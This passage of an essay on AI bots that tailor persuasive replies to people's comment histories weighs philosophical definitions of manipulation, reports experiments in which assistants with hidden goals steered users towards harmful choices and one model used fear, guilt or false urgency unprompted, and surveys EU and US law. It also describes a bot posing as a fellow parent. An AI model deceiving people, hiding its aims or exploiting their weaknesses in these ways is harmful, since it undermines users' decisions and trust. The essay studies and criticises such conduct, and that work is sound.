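Most people would probably accept the ambulance reply and object to the fake-parent one, which resembles the invented identities in the Zurich experiment. The silent parenting reply is harder to judge, and it is the kind a personalised bot is most likely to write, because nothing requires the bot to explain why it chose an argument. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, and the silent reply meets some of them but not others.

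### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. Persuasion offers reasons that people can weigh, and coercion leaves them only one sensible option, but both happen in the open. People who discover they were manipulated feel "played" because they realise they didn't understand their own motives at the time.

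The weaknesses can be biases that most people share or one person's particular worries and circumstances, so the definition suits personalised bots well. Susser and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist whose adverts appear only to people suspected of having depression, and only at the hours when they are thought to feel worst. The fake-parent reply targets Sam in much the same way and also contains a lie.

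Sam can see why the ambulance reply and the open parenting reply might appeal. The silent parenting reply is covert because Sam can see its argument about children but can't see that the bot chose it because of posts in another forum. Whether it is also manipulative depends on whether a parent's concern for a child counts as a weakness. Susser and colleagues include people's "specific fears, anxieties, hopes, and desires" among such weaknesses, which suggests that it could. Yet a parent who learns that a road is dangerous and wants it closed isn't making a mistake. Susser and colleagues also suggest that manipulation may come in degrees, in which case the silent parenting reply would fall somewhere in the middle.

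Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that secrecy is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. Mental processes we don't notice shape many of our decisions without anyone manipulating us. People can also be manipulated when they know what is happening. For example, house buyers may realise that an estate agent has filled the kitchen with the smell of fresh cookies to tempt them, and customers may realise that a company has made a subscription exhausting to cancel.

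Suppose the bot told Sam, "I'm writing at 3 a.m. because tired people are easier to persuade." Nothing is hidden, but few people would call that fair. Susser and colleagues would answer that once we know about an influence, we can take it into account like any other fact. That is a good answer for a rested person, but it is much less convincing for Sam, because being tired may make it harder to take the influence into account.

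It is also unclear what has to stay hidden. Klenk notes that it could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the origin of the message. If hiding the origin is enough, every unlabelled message from an AI is manipulative, including the ambulance reply. Klenk also worries about responsibility. If manipulation stops once someone exposes it, the obvious remedy is to train people to spot it, when regulating the people doing it would be better.

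### Too little reflection, or a mistake

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. By this standard, the wording of the silent parenting reply matters more than where the bot got its information. If the bot gives the street's collision figures, Sam has something to reason about, which may not be true if it only asks Sam to picture a child being hit. The fake-parent reply does badly because the bot has timed it for when Sam is least able to think.

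Klenk objects to definitions of this kind on two grounds. First, we often believe a trustworthy witness or follow a sensible rule of thumb without deliberating and without being manipulated. Second, charm and peer pressure can manipulate people who are thinking perfectly well. The word "sufficiently" also leaves a lot to judgement, especially on Reddit, where even an honest reply may be only a sentence long.

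According to the philosopher Robert Noggle, beliefs should ideally be true, desires should be for things we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating people means leading them away from these ideals, and in the version that Klenk discusses, the manipulator must intend to trick them in this way. If the road is dangerous for children, the silent parenting reply gives Sam a true belief and a reasonable level of worry, so it isn't manipulative, however the bot found out about the child. The reply would be manipulative if the bot exaggerated the danger because parents are easy to frighten.

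The silent reply doesn't seem deceptive, though a critic might say that it also leaves Sam with a false belief, that the bot mentioned children by chance. People rarely explain why they chose one argument over another, and we don't usually think they have deceived us by keeping quiet about it. By contrast, the bot has to say something untrue to make Sam believe that a fellow parent is writing.

Noggle's account is hard to apply to automated systems because it requires an intention. Klenk describes website software that tests different designs and automatically keeps the one that sells the most. That design may be deceptive, even though the site's owner only wanted more sales and never asked how the software achieved them. Similarly, a bot that tries thousands of replies and keeps those that change the most minds may end up frightening parents without anyone having decided that it should.

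### Not caring about reasons

Klenk's own definition, which is meant to cover such cases, counts an influence as manipulative if it aims at some effect and the method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. The manipulator need not intend to harm or mislead anyone. Fraudsters who write to a parent posing as their child in distress, for example, will use any method that works, and they lie because lying works. The definition can also apply to the function of an automated system, so it doesn't require a view on whether AI has intentions.

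On Klenk's account, whether a reply is manipulative depends on why the bot sent it. Suppose two bots send Sam the same silent parenting reply. One looked for considerations that matter in Sam's situation and chose street safety because it matters to a parent. The other wrote a dozen replies and sent the one it predicted would move Sam the most. Only the second bot manipulated Sam. The reward models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested chose replies in the second way. Even the ambulance reply, the most innocent of the four, would count as manipulation if a bot chose it that way, so Klenk's account is stricter about that reply than the other accounts are.

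Klenk suggests comparing what a system sent a person with what it would have sent if its aim had been to reveal reasons to that person. A large difference would be a sign of manipulation. An operator could try this by prompting the same model twice, once to inform Sam and once to persuade Sam. Someone would still have to decide what counts as revealing a reason, and Klenk accepts that this part of the definition needs more work. He also sees a risk that the definition will classify all generative AI as manipulative, because such systems produce likely text without regard to reasons. The definition would then be no help in telling acceptable bots from unacceptable ones.

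### What Sam would endorse

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) judges a statement by its effect on people's beliefs and choices, regardless of the speaker's motives. The standard is what people would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have seen all the relevant publicly available information and had enough time to think about it. Tarsney calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from the ones they would endorse in those conditions. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make someone choose an option that they would, in those conditions, consider worse than what they would have chosen without the statement.

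Suppose Sam thinks there is a 40% chance that ambulances will get through without delay, but would say 60% after reading everything available and thinking it over. A reply that lowers Sam's estimate to 30% is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 90%, because each leaves Sam 30 points from the considered answer instead of 20. A reply that raises it to 75% overshoots but is not deceptive, because it leaves Sam only 15 points away.

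Tarsney asks what the informed Sam would approve of the actual Sam doing, which can differ from what the informed Sam would do. For example, the informed Sam has already read the council's plan for the road, but might still approve of the actual Sam reading it before taking sides.

This definition covers misleading truths. Tarsney's example is a politician who says some people may have to pay more tax, knowing that everyone will. The ambulance reply could mislead in the same way if the barrier does open for emergency vehicles but the ambulance service has warned that it often jams. Sam might then support a plan they would reject after reading the warning, and definitions based on secrecy or lies would not explain what had gone wrong.

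The test's weakness is that a trick can pass it. If Sam would have supported the road closure after reading everything, the bot's reply posing as a parent moves Sam towards that same view, so it doesn't count as manipulative about the road. It could still count as deceptive about who was speaking, but only if the truth about the account was publicly available. Many people would say the bot manipulated Sam regardless of what Sam would have concluded about the road.

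### Where the definitions disagree

The table gives each definition's verdict on the four replies, assuming that everything they say about the road is true.

| Manipulation means | Ambulance | Open parenting | Silent parenting | Fake parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Influence that engages too little reflection | No | No | Depends on the wording | Yes |
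| Leading someone away from ideals of belief, desire or emotion | No | No | Only if it provokes undue fear | Yes |
| Influence chosen without the aim of revealing reasons | Depends on how the bot chose it | Depends on how the bot chose it | Depends on how the bot chose it | Yes |
| Leading someone to a choice they wouldn't endorse | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | Depends on the result |

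Only the hidden-influence definition treats concealment itself as part of what is wrong with the silent parenting reply. Under the others, it makes no direct difference whether Sam knows that the bot has read the posts, which seems to miss something, since Sam could reasonably be annoyed to find out. One way to judge how much the concealment matters is to ask whether the reply would still work if Sam knew why the bot had chosen it. Secrecy contributed little if Sam would still agree that road safety matters to a parent, but the bot was relying on Sam's ignorance if Sam would feel tricked and dismiss the argument.

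An operator could avoid any influence that counts as manipulative under any definition. Klenk discusses a similar proposal by Kenton and colleagues, who count an influence as manipulative if it bypasses rationality, tricks people or puts pressure on them. They reasoned that a broader definition makes a system safer, but conceded that theirs might be too broad. Klenk objects that a combined definition wrongly includes whatever any of its parts wrongly includes, and that it groups together problems that need different solutions. For example, a label saying that an AI wrote the message might help against hidden influence but would do little against pressure.

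These are good objections to a theory of manipulation, but they matter less to someone running a bot that replies to strangers. Wrongly rejecting the silent parenting reply would do very little harm, because the bot could send the ambulance reply instead.

### Profiles of what works on a person

Both parenting replies depend on a fact about Sam's life. A persuasion profile instead records which kinds of appeal work on a person. Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles pointed out in 2010 that a profile built for one goal can be reused for another.

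A bot might find that Sam ignores experts but gives way when told that most of the neighbours agree. This tendency isn't specific to roads, so a lender or a political campaign could use it just as well as a moderator. A record of it also looks harmless because it reveals no illness or debt, so Sam might see no reason to object to anyone storing or selling it.

Such a profile would be hard to build from Sam's replies alone. Suppose that appeals to the neighbours work on Sam 30% of the time and appeals to experts 20% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a bot would have to try each kind of appeal about 290 times:

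(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290

A moderation bot will never argue with Sam that often. It could act on weaker evidence and accept more mistakes, or use what worked on similar people. A platform or an assistant that Sam uses every day could collect far more evidence. Klenk expects future systems to build persuasion profiles and write the matching messages with no human involved. Nobody knows how much this would add, because the large British experiments never matched the strategy to the person.

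Using a persuasion profile comes close to what Klenk means by manipulation, since the bot picks an appeal because it has worked before. A more innocent use is to cite an expert to someone who has good reasons to trust experts, which gives that person evidence they value. But the profile shows only that an appeal worked, not why, so the operator can't tell whether Sam found it convincing on reflection or was simply worn down by it.

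### Don't all good speakers do this?

A doctor explains an operation differently to a frightened patient than to a nurse. Teachers, barristers and friends also fit their words to the listener, usually without announcing it. Some acceptable influence doesn't work by giving reasons at all. Klenk mentions dressing smartly for a job interview, which is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and doesn't seem manipulative. It can therefore seem unfair to let a neighbour, but not a bot, mention children when trying to persuade a parent.

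One reply is that the listener can usually see what a human speaker is doing. If a friend mentions Sam's child, Sam knows how the friend knows. Susser and colleagues argue that we can usually recognise the influences around us and allow for them, which is why we don't feel constantly manipulated. But Sam can't allow for a profile without knowing that it exists. This reply doesn't hold bots to a special standard, because it applies equally to a salesman who has secretly looked up a customer's debts before a meeting, and most of us would think that he had behaved badly too.

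Tarsney does argue for a special standard for AI, because an AI and the person it is persuading are less evenly matched than two people. We tolerate mild deception from lawyers and advertisers partly because we expect it, and partly because people have roughly similar abilities, which limits how far anyone can mislead us without an outright lie. An AI might have no such limit. People may also come to trust it too readily. Tarsney says he relies so blindly on navigation apps that one could easily route him past particular billboards or restaurants. A bot that has processed years of Sam's posts has a great deal of information about Sam, who may not know who runs it.

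The evidence so far supports only part of this argument. In large experiments, information about the person has made AI only very slightly more persuasive. AI's clearer advantage is that it can produce facts and arguments faster than anyone can check them, which a generic bot can also do. Unequal abilities are therefore a better reason to hold all persuasive AI to a high standard than to single out personalised replies.

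A bot can also reach far more people than a human persuader can. Tarsney points out that language models can write individual messages to millions of people, and can pose as large numbers of people to make an opinion look popular. Scale doesn't make an innocent message manipulative, but it multiplies the harm from a slightly misleading one. Private tailoring also makes it harder for people to compare the messages they receive. A campaign could tell parents that the closure will protect children and tell shopkeepers that it will bring in customers, and nobody would see both messages. Replies in a public thread are easier to check, although readers would have to look for the pattern.

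Good speakers also tailor what they say to their audience, so tailoring isn't wrong in itself. But this comparison doesn't excuse the fake-parent reply, because a human speaker who invented a child to win an argument would also be manipulating people.

### Does a good end change the verdict?

Intervention bots usually have respectable aims, such as calming a quarrel. According to Susser and colleagues, manipulation harms people even when it helps them get what they want, because it harms the way they decide. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears. That person would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation may sometimes be justified, such as when it is the only way to save someone in immediate danger, but they expect such cases to be rare.

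Klenk and Hancock (2019) replied that only empirical testing can show that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. They have a point if losing autonomy means becoming less able to run your own life. Someone would have to measure that, and one silent reply about road safety is unlikely to make Sam much less independent. But Susser and colleagues also count it as a loss of autonomy when Sam acts for reasons that somebody else secretly arranged. In that sense, the harm is done as soon as the reply works, whether or not Sam makes worse decisions afterwards.

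El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) go further in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They hold that deception and a lack of transparency always bypass people's rational decision-making, and so do serious harm whatever the outcome. This view fits the fake-parent reply but is too strong for the silent parenting reply, because Sam can weigh an argument about road safety without knowing why the bot chose it.

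Tarsney rejects well-meant deception by AI for a different reason. A system designed to give people justified beliefs might hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines so that people stay confident that vaccines are generally safe. It might also exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise. If this were allowed, the system's developers or regulators would in practice decide which beliefs are justified and what is good for people. The operator of Sam's bot would be in the same position. Persuading Sam to accept the closure means taking sides in local politics, even if the aim is to calm a quarrel.

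Consent may affect whether a tactic is acceptable. Klenk imagines a health assistant that looks at someone's purchases and says, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Some people might choose such an app because they want to be shamed into eating better, and Klenk leaves open whether their choice makes the tactic acceptable. Their choice does make the app's message easier to defend than a reply from an account that Sam has never dealt with.

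A good goal is also a weak excuse for dishonesty if honest means would work just as well. In the conspiracy-theory dialogues, most of the effect disappeared when the model could not use evidence and reasoned argument, while openly stating the aim to persuade made no clear difference. An operator who wants to justify the fake-parent reply would have to show that the ambulance reply wouldn't work and that the result mattered enough to excuse a lie.

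### Counting manipulative tactics

To measure manipulation, researchers have to turn one of these definitions into something they can count. The largest attempt is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The others read cards that favoured one option.

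The researchers gave the model the same kind of persuasive goal in two versions of the conversation. In one, they told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A second language model then checked the replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model had been told to manipulate. It also found at least one in 8.8% of replies in the other version, so the model sometimes used these tactics to pursue its goal without being told to.

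The extra tactics mostly didn't change more minds. On public policy, both versions did better than the cards on three of the four outcomes, with no significant difference between the two. The model told to manipulate had an advantage on only a few outcomes, such as reversing people's preferences about supplements. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those in which it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model may, for example, have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

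Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country may not predict results in another. Because the experiments had no group that talked to an AI with an openly stated goal and no manipulative tactics, they can't show how much of the change came from manipulation and how much from an ordinary conversation containing relevant facts. The Google DeepMind team didn't test personalisation but suggested it for future work.

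The list of tactics would also miss the replies that are hardest to judge. The silent parenting reply contains no threats, guilt or false promises. Even the fake-parent reply might pass without the part about being terrified, because a false identity isn't one of the eight tactics. Klenk had already noted that a sentence such as "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, and a reader can't tell which from the words alone. To detect the silent parenting reply, a checker would need to see what data the bot had used and how it had chosen the message.

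### Giving an assistant a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how people's ratings of their options changed, rather than counting tactics. The 233 participants imagined either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a suspiciously cheap product that probably didn't exist, or one with a low price but an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

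One assistant tried to help. Another secretly earned points for steering people away from the good option, and earned the most when they chose one particular harmful option. A third had the same secret goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Assistant | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
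| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal, but the gap is large either way. As in the Google DeepMind experiments, adding explicit tactics made little difference. Most people also found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% said so of the assistant with only a hidden goal, compared with 97.5% for the helpful one. Of those who talked with the assistant with only a hidden goal, 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, as did 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics.

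Participants couldn't lose money, so they had less reason to be careful than real buyers, and they couldn't look up independent reviews because the products were invented. The researchers also decided which options were harmful. In the purchase scenarios, their judgement comes fairly close to Tarsney's test, because few people would endorse buying a product that doesn't exist. The match is less clear in the emotional scenarios, where someone might reasonably want to vent to a friend before dealing with a problem.

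The helpful assistant and the two manipulative ones all received the participant's scores on a personality questionnaire, so the trial can't show whether personal data made manipulation more effective. The researchers told the manipulative assistants to consider the vulnerabilities associated with each person's traits. The trial does show how little the data reveal about an assistant's purpose. If Sam checked what an assistant had stored, the profile might look the same whether the assistant was meant to help or harm.

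### Adapting to signals people don't know they are sending

*Sensed but Not Told* comes closest to testing the undisclosed tailoring in the parenting reply, although it used bodily signals instead of old posts. Each of 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset and had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. Participants did not learn that the chatbot received these measurements until after the second conversation.

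Before they knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on a seven-point scale when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with signals and 12 of 46 without. These differences are large compared with the effects of personal data in the British experiments, but a study of 24 people can easily overestimate an effect.

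It is also unclear whether reading people's bodies helped. When the researchers switched off the signals, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. They didn't test a chatbot with the same instructions but someone else's heart rate. With the signals on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more plain statements, which may have sounded more convincing whether or not it had judged anyone's mood correctly.

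After participants learned about the signals, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot could explain some of the change. People's opinions showed no clear similar change. Participants may have thought less of the chatbot while continuing to move towards its position, though a study this small could easily have missed a difference.

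Even after the disclosure, people found it hard to see the influence. One participant knew about the signals but said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." The open parenting reply has the same limitation. Sam learns from it that the bot has read the posts, but to know what difference they made, Sam would need to see what the bot would have written without them.

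## What does the law allow?

Suppose Sam lives in an EU country and a company runs the bot. EU data protection law applies as soon as the bot collects Sam's comments. The EU's ban on manipulative AI is much narrower, because it covers only systems that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. In the United States, most of what the bot does would probably be legal.

### Are Sam's comments personal data?

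The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects any information about an identified or identifiable person, including information they have published. It therefore covers Sam's comments if someone could work out who is behind the account. In *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a way of identifying someone doesn't count if it is illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Lermen and colleagues' agent named many online commenters for a few dollars each, so an operator would struggle to argue that nobody could identify Sam.

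The GDPR also covers operators outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. It exempts purely personal activities, but the Court decided in *Lindqvist* (C-101/01, 2003) that this exemption doesn't cover publishing details about other people on an open website. A hobbyist whose bot replies to Sam in public would therefore probably have to comply too.

### Finding a legal basis for profiling

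The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, economic situation, interests or behaviour. The definition doesn't require a stored profile. If an operator uses a model to infer from Sam's comments that Sam is short of money, the operator has profiled Sam, even if it keeps no record of the inference.

Profiling is lawful only if the operator has one of six legal bases. Consent is one, but it must be specific and informed, so accepting Reddit's user agreement doesn't allow another company to profile Sam. The operator can't rely on a contract or a legal obligation either, because it has no contract with Sam and no law requires it to reply. A council or public university might rely on a task the law gives it. A company would almost certainly have to rely on its "legitimate interests".

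To do so, the operator must have a lawful aim, the processing must be necessary for that aim, and Sam's interests must not outweigh it. Calming an abusive exchange is easy to defend as an aim, but necessity is harder to show. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court held that processing isn't necessary if the operator could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. A generic reply is less intrusive, and in the largest experiments generic messages were almost as persuasive as personalised ones. An operator with no evidence that Sam's history improves its replies may therefore fail this test.

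When weighing Sam's interests, the operator has to consider what Sam could reasonably expect. Sam would expect people in the politics forum to have read the thread, but probably wouldn't expect a company to have read the debt forum. The amount of data matters as well. In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024), the Court held that a social network can't target advertising using all the personal data it has collected, without any limit on the data's age or type. The principle behind the ruling, data minimisation, applies to every use of personal data, not only advertising.

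### Health and political data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data revealing certain sensitive matters, including health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. It covers data revealing insomnia, which is a health matter, but debt isn't on the list, so Sam's overdraft has only the GDPR's ordinary protection.

The prohibition also covers sensitive facts that someone could infer. In Case C-184/20 (2022), an ethics commission acting under a Lithuanian law published officials' declarations of private interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name involved using sensitive data, because a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, posting in an insomnia forum can reveal something about Sam's health, whatever the post says.

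The prohibition might still apply to the operator even if Sam is there only because of a sleepless toddler. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court held that orders from an online pharmacy were health data even though customers might have been buying for somebody else. It had already held in the Meta case that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. Aiming to capture only topics and writing style, as Cima and colleagues did, would therefore not be a defence on its own.

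The Meta judgment also extends the prohibition to ordinary data that a company collects together with sensitive data without being able to separate the two. A bot that loads Sam's entire history into a prompt similarly mixes them, although its operator could filter out some forums first. Taken literally, these rulings make almost any long comment history sensitive, since most people eventually mention an illness or a political view. The Court hasn't decided how far the rulings apply to a language model that reads a history once to write a reply.

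The operator's best defence is the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". In the Meta case, the Court required that the person had clearly and deliberately chosen to make the data accessible to the general public. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, it also matters whether the person published the sensitive fact themselves or someone else inferred it. If Sam wrote "I've had insomnia for years" in an open forum, the exception would probably cover that statement, but it wouldn't cover a model's guess that Sam is depressed. It is less clear how the exception applies to posts under a pseudonym, because Sam made the insomnia public without revealing who had it.

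*Schrems v Meta* narrows the exception further. Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this didn't allow Meta to personalise advertising using other data about his orientation, obtained from outside its platform. Even where the exception applies, it lifts only the special prohibition, so the operator still needs a legal basis.

### What the operator has to tell Sam

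When an operator gets someone's data from a source other than that person and uses the data to contact them, Article 14 of the GDPR requires it to inform them no later than the first message. The operator must say who it is, why it is using the data and on what legal basis, what kinds of data it has and where the data came from. A short statement in the reply with a link to the details would probably be enough.

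The duty to inform people has an exception where doing so would take disproportionate effort. In 2019, Poland's regulator rejected Bisnode's claim to this exception and fined the company for not informing most of the millions of business owners whose records it had compiled from public registers. The claim would be even weaker for a bot that is already writing to Sam.

Article 14 doesn't require the operator to explain each message. The operator could comply by giving notice that the bot reads public comment histories to tailor its replies, without disclosing that the parenting forum had prompted the bot's point about children. Sam could ask for a copy of the data, including anything the operator had inferred and kept, but would get little if the bot stored nothing.

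Sam can also object to profiling based on legitimate interests. The operator must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override Sam's interests, and it must always stop if the profiling is for direct marketing. It must tell Sam about this right clearly, and separately from other information, by the first message, but by then the bot has already read Sam's history once.

The GDPR separately restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A calming reply is unlikely to have such an effect, but automatically banning Sam from a forum based on a profile might.

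### Does it help to call it research?

The law is more lenient towards research. Researchers can often reuse data that someone collected for another purpose, and they don't have to inform people if doing so would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. That might excuse them from telling Sam about an experiment before it ends. They must adopt safeguards, such as collecting as little data as possible, and they still need a legal basis. They can use health or political data only if EU or national law supports it or another exception applies.

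The University of Zurich is outside the EU, but its team profiled Reddit users without knowing where they all lived, so the GDPR may have covered some of them. The GDPR's research exception might have allowed the team to keep the profiling secret from posters. Inventing a rape victim would be harder to defend, because the GDPR also requires fairness.

EU governments have considered tying the research rules more closely to ethics. A draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026) listed ethical standards among the factors for deciding whether a project is scientific research. It also treated agreeing to take part in a study as a safeguard, separate from consenting to the use of data. If a final law kept that wording, researchers who ignored a forum's rules might find it harder to claim the research exceptions.

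### What the digital omnibus would change

The draft is part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The changes to the AI Act are already law, but those to the GDPR are not. EU governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own. Lawmakers had been aiming for a vote in February 2027, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws*. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that divisions within the Parliament's largest group had paused its work. The existing GDPR still applies to Sam's bot.

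The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data to exclude some data that somebody could still use to identify a person. That might have helped operators who read pseudonymous accounts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal of this change from an early Council text, along with changes to the rule on automated decisions. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that EU governments kept the existing definition in their October position.

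A proposed new article on AI could matter more. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the campaign group that Schrems founded, the October text would generally treat the use of personal data "in the context of AI" as a legitimate interest, which would allow it without consent. People could still object. If noyb is right, the company behind Sam's bot would find a legal basis much more easily. The June draft was more cautious because its explanatory text still required companies to meet all the other conditions for legitimate interests. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* explains that the EU's data protection authorities consider a special provision unnecessary because existing guidance already allows companies to rely on legitimate interests when they develop and deploy AI models.

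The omnibus would also excuse AI developers who take proper steps to avoid collecting sensitive data but collect some by accident. In the June draft, this exception did not apply to sensitive data that a system acquires directly while in use, so it would not cover a bot that looks up Sam's posts about insomnia to answer Sam.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two of the bans in Article 5 concern the use of AI to influence people.

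The first ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To break it, a system must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies if the system has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not its objective. Unlike Noggle's account of manipulation, it could cover a bot that learns by trial and error to frighten parents.

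The second ban covers AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Its thresholds for distorted behaviour and significant harm are similar to those of the first ban. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation. Loneliness and grievances, which anyone may experience, are excluded. Sam's debts might qualify if they are serious, but being awake at three in the morning probably wouldn't.

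The guidelines list messages tailored to someone's personal data as an example of a manipulative technique when the messages influence that person enough to cause significant harm. Under the guidelines, ordinary persuasion and personalised advertising can still be lawful. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on factors such as its severity, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible.

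The fake-parent reply is deceptive, but the ban probably doesn't cover it, because changing Sam's mind about a road is unlikely to cause significant harm. A bot that used the same trick to sell Sam a ruinous loan could break both bans. A small harm to each of many forum members, such as the loss of trust on r/ChangeMyView, is harder to fit under either ban. The AI omnibus added two more bans, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, but neither concerns persuasion. They have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

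### The duty to say that a bot is a bot

Article 50 of the AI Act is more useful to Sam. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction, unless this is already obvious. A company that builds a bot on someone else's model and runs it under its own name can count as the provider.

The omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the duty to inform people still took effect on 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. A separate rule requires a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content, including text. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with this rule, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Software can detect the mark, but Sam wouldn't see it, so the mark doesn't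 replace the duty to inform people.

Bär and colleagues used accounts that looked like ordinary people's, so it wasn't obvious that they were automated. A company that used such accounts today would break Article 50 of the EU AI Act unless it told people that a machine was writing. Researchers might not, because the Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but that exemption doesn't extend to the GDPR.

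Article 50 doesn't require a bot to reveal that it has read someone's history or is trying to change their mind. It does require operators to tell people when AI is recognising their emotions from biometric data. This rule could cover the chatbot in *Sensed but Not Told*, which adapted to people's heart rate, but not a bot that guesses Sam's mood from comments.

### Does an unpaid bot count as advertising?

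The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, prohibits platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data. It defines an advert as something a platform is paid to display to promote a message. A bot's reply is an ordinary comment, not a paid advert, so this rule doesn't cover it. If Reddit ran the bot itself, other parts of the Act could apply, such as the duty to explain in its terms how it moderates content, including by automated means.

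The regulation on political advertising (2024/900), most of which has applied since October 2025, could cover an unpaid bot because it includes messages that campaigners produce in-house as well as paid ones. The message must come from or on behalf of a political actor, or be designed and likely to influence a vote or a legislative or regulatory process, including a local one. A bot that only asks Sam to stop insulting people falls outside this definition. A campaign's bot that argues for closing the road might fall within it, although the regulation exempts political opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

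If the regulation applies, an operator that targets people online must have collected their personal data from them, with their separate and explicit consent to its use for political advertising. The operator can't use sensitive data for profiling. A campaign that took Sam's posts from Reddit would fail the first two conditions. The campaign could argue that a public reply isn't targeting because everyone in the thread can see it, but the regulation's definition covers tailored messages addressed to a particular person. Whether that includes a personalised comment is still unsettled.

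### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Its main federal protection is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A company that posed as a parent to sell someone a loan could violate the Act, but a volunteer arguing about a road isn't engaged in commerce. The Act also mostly doesn't cover genuine non-profit organisations.

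Around 20 states have general privacy laws, but these usually exclude information that people have made public. California's law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, and Sam's open posts would largely fall outside it, but it may cover inferences drawn from them. In 2022, California's attorney general advised that people can ask a business for the inferences it holds about them, even if it drew them from public information. Many other states let people opt out of profiling only when it is used for significant decisions, such as those about loans or jobs. Washington State's health privacy law covers inferred health data, as EU law does, but it also excludes information that people have made public.

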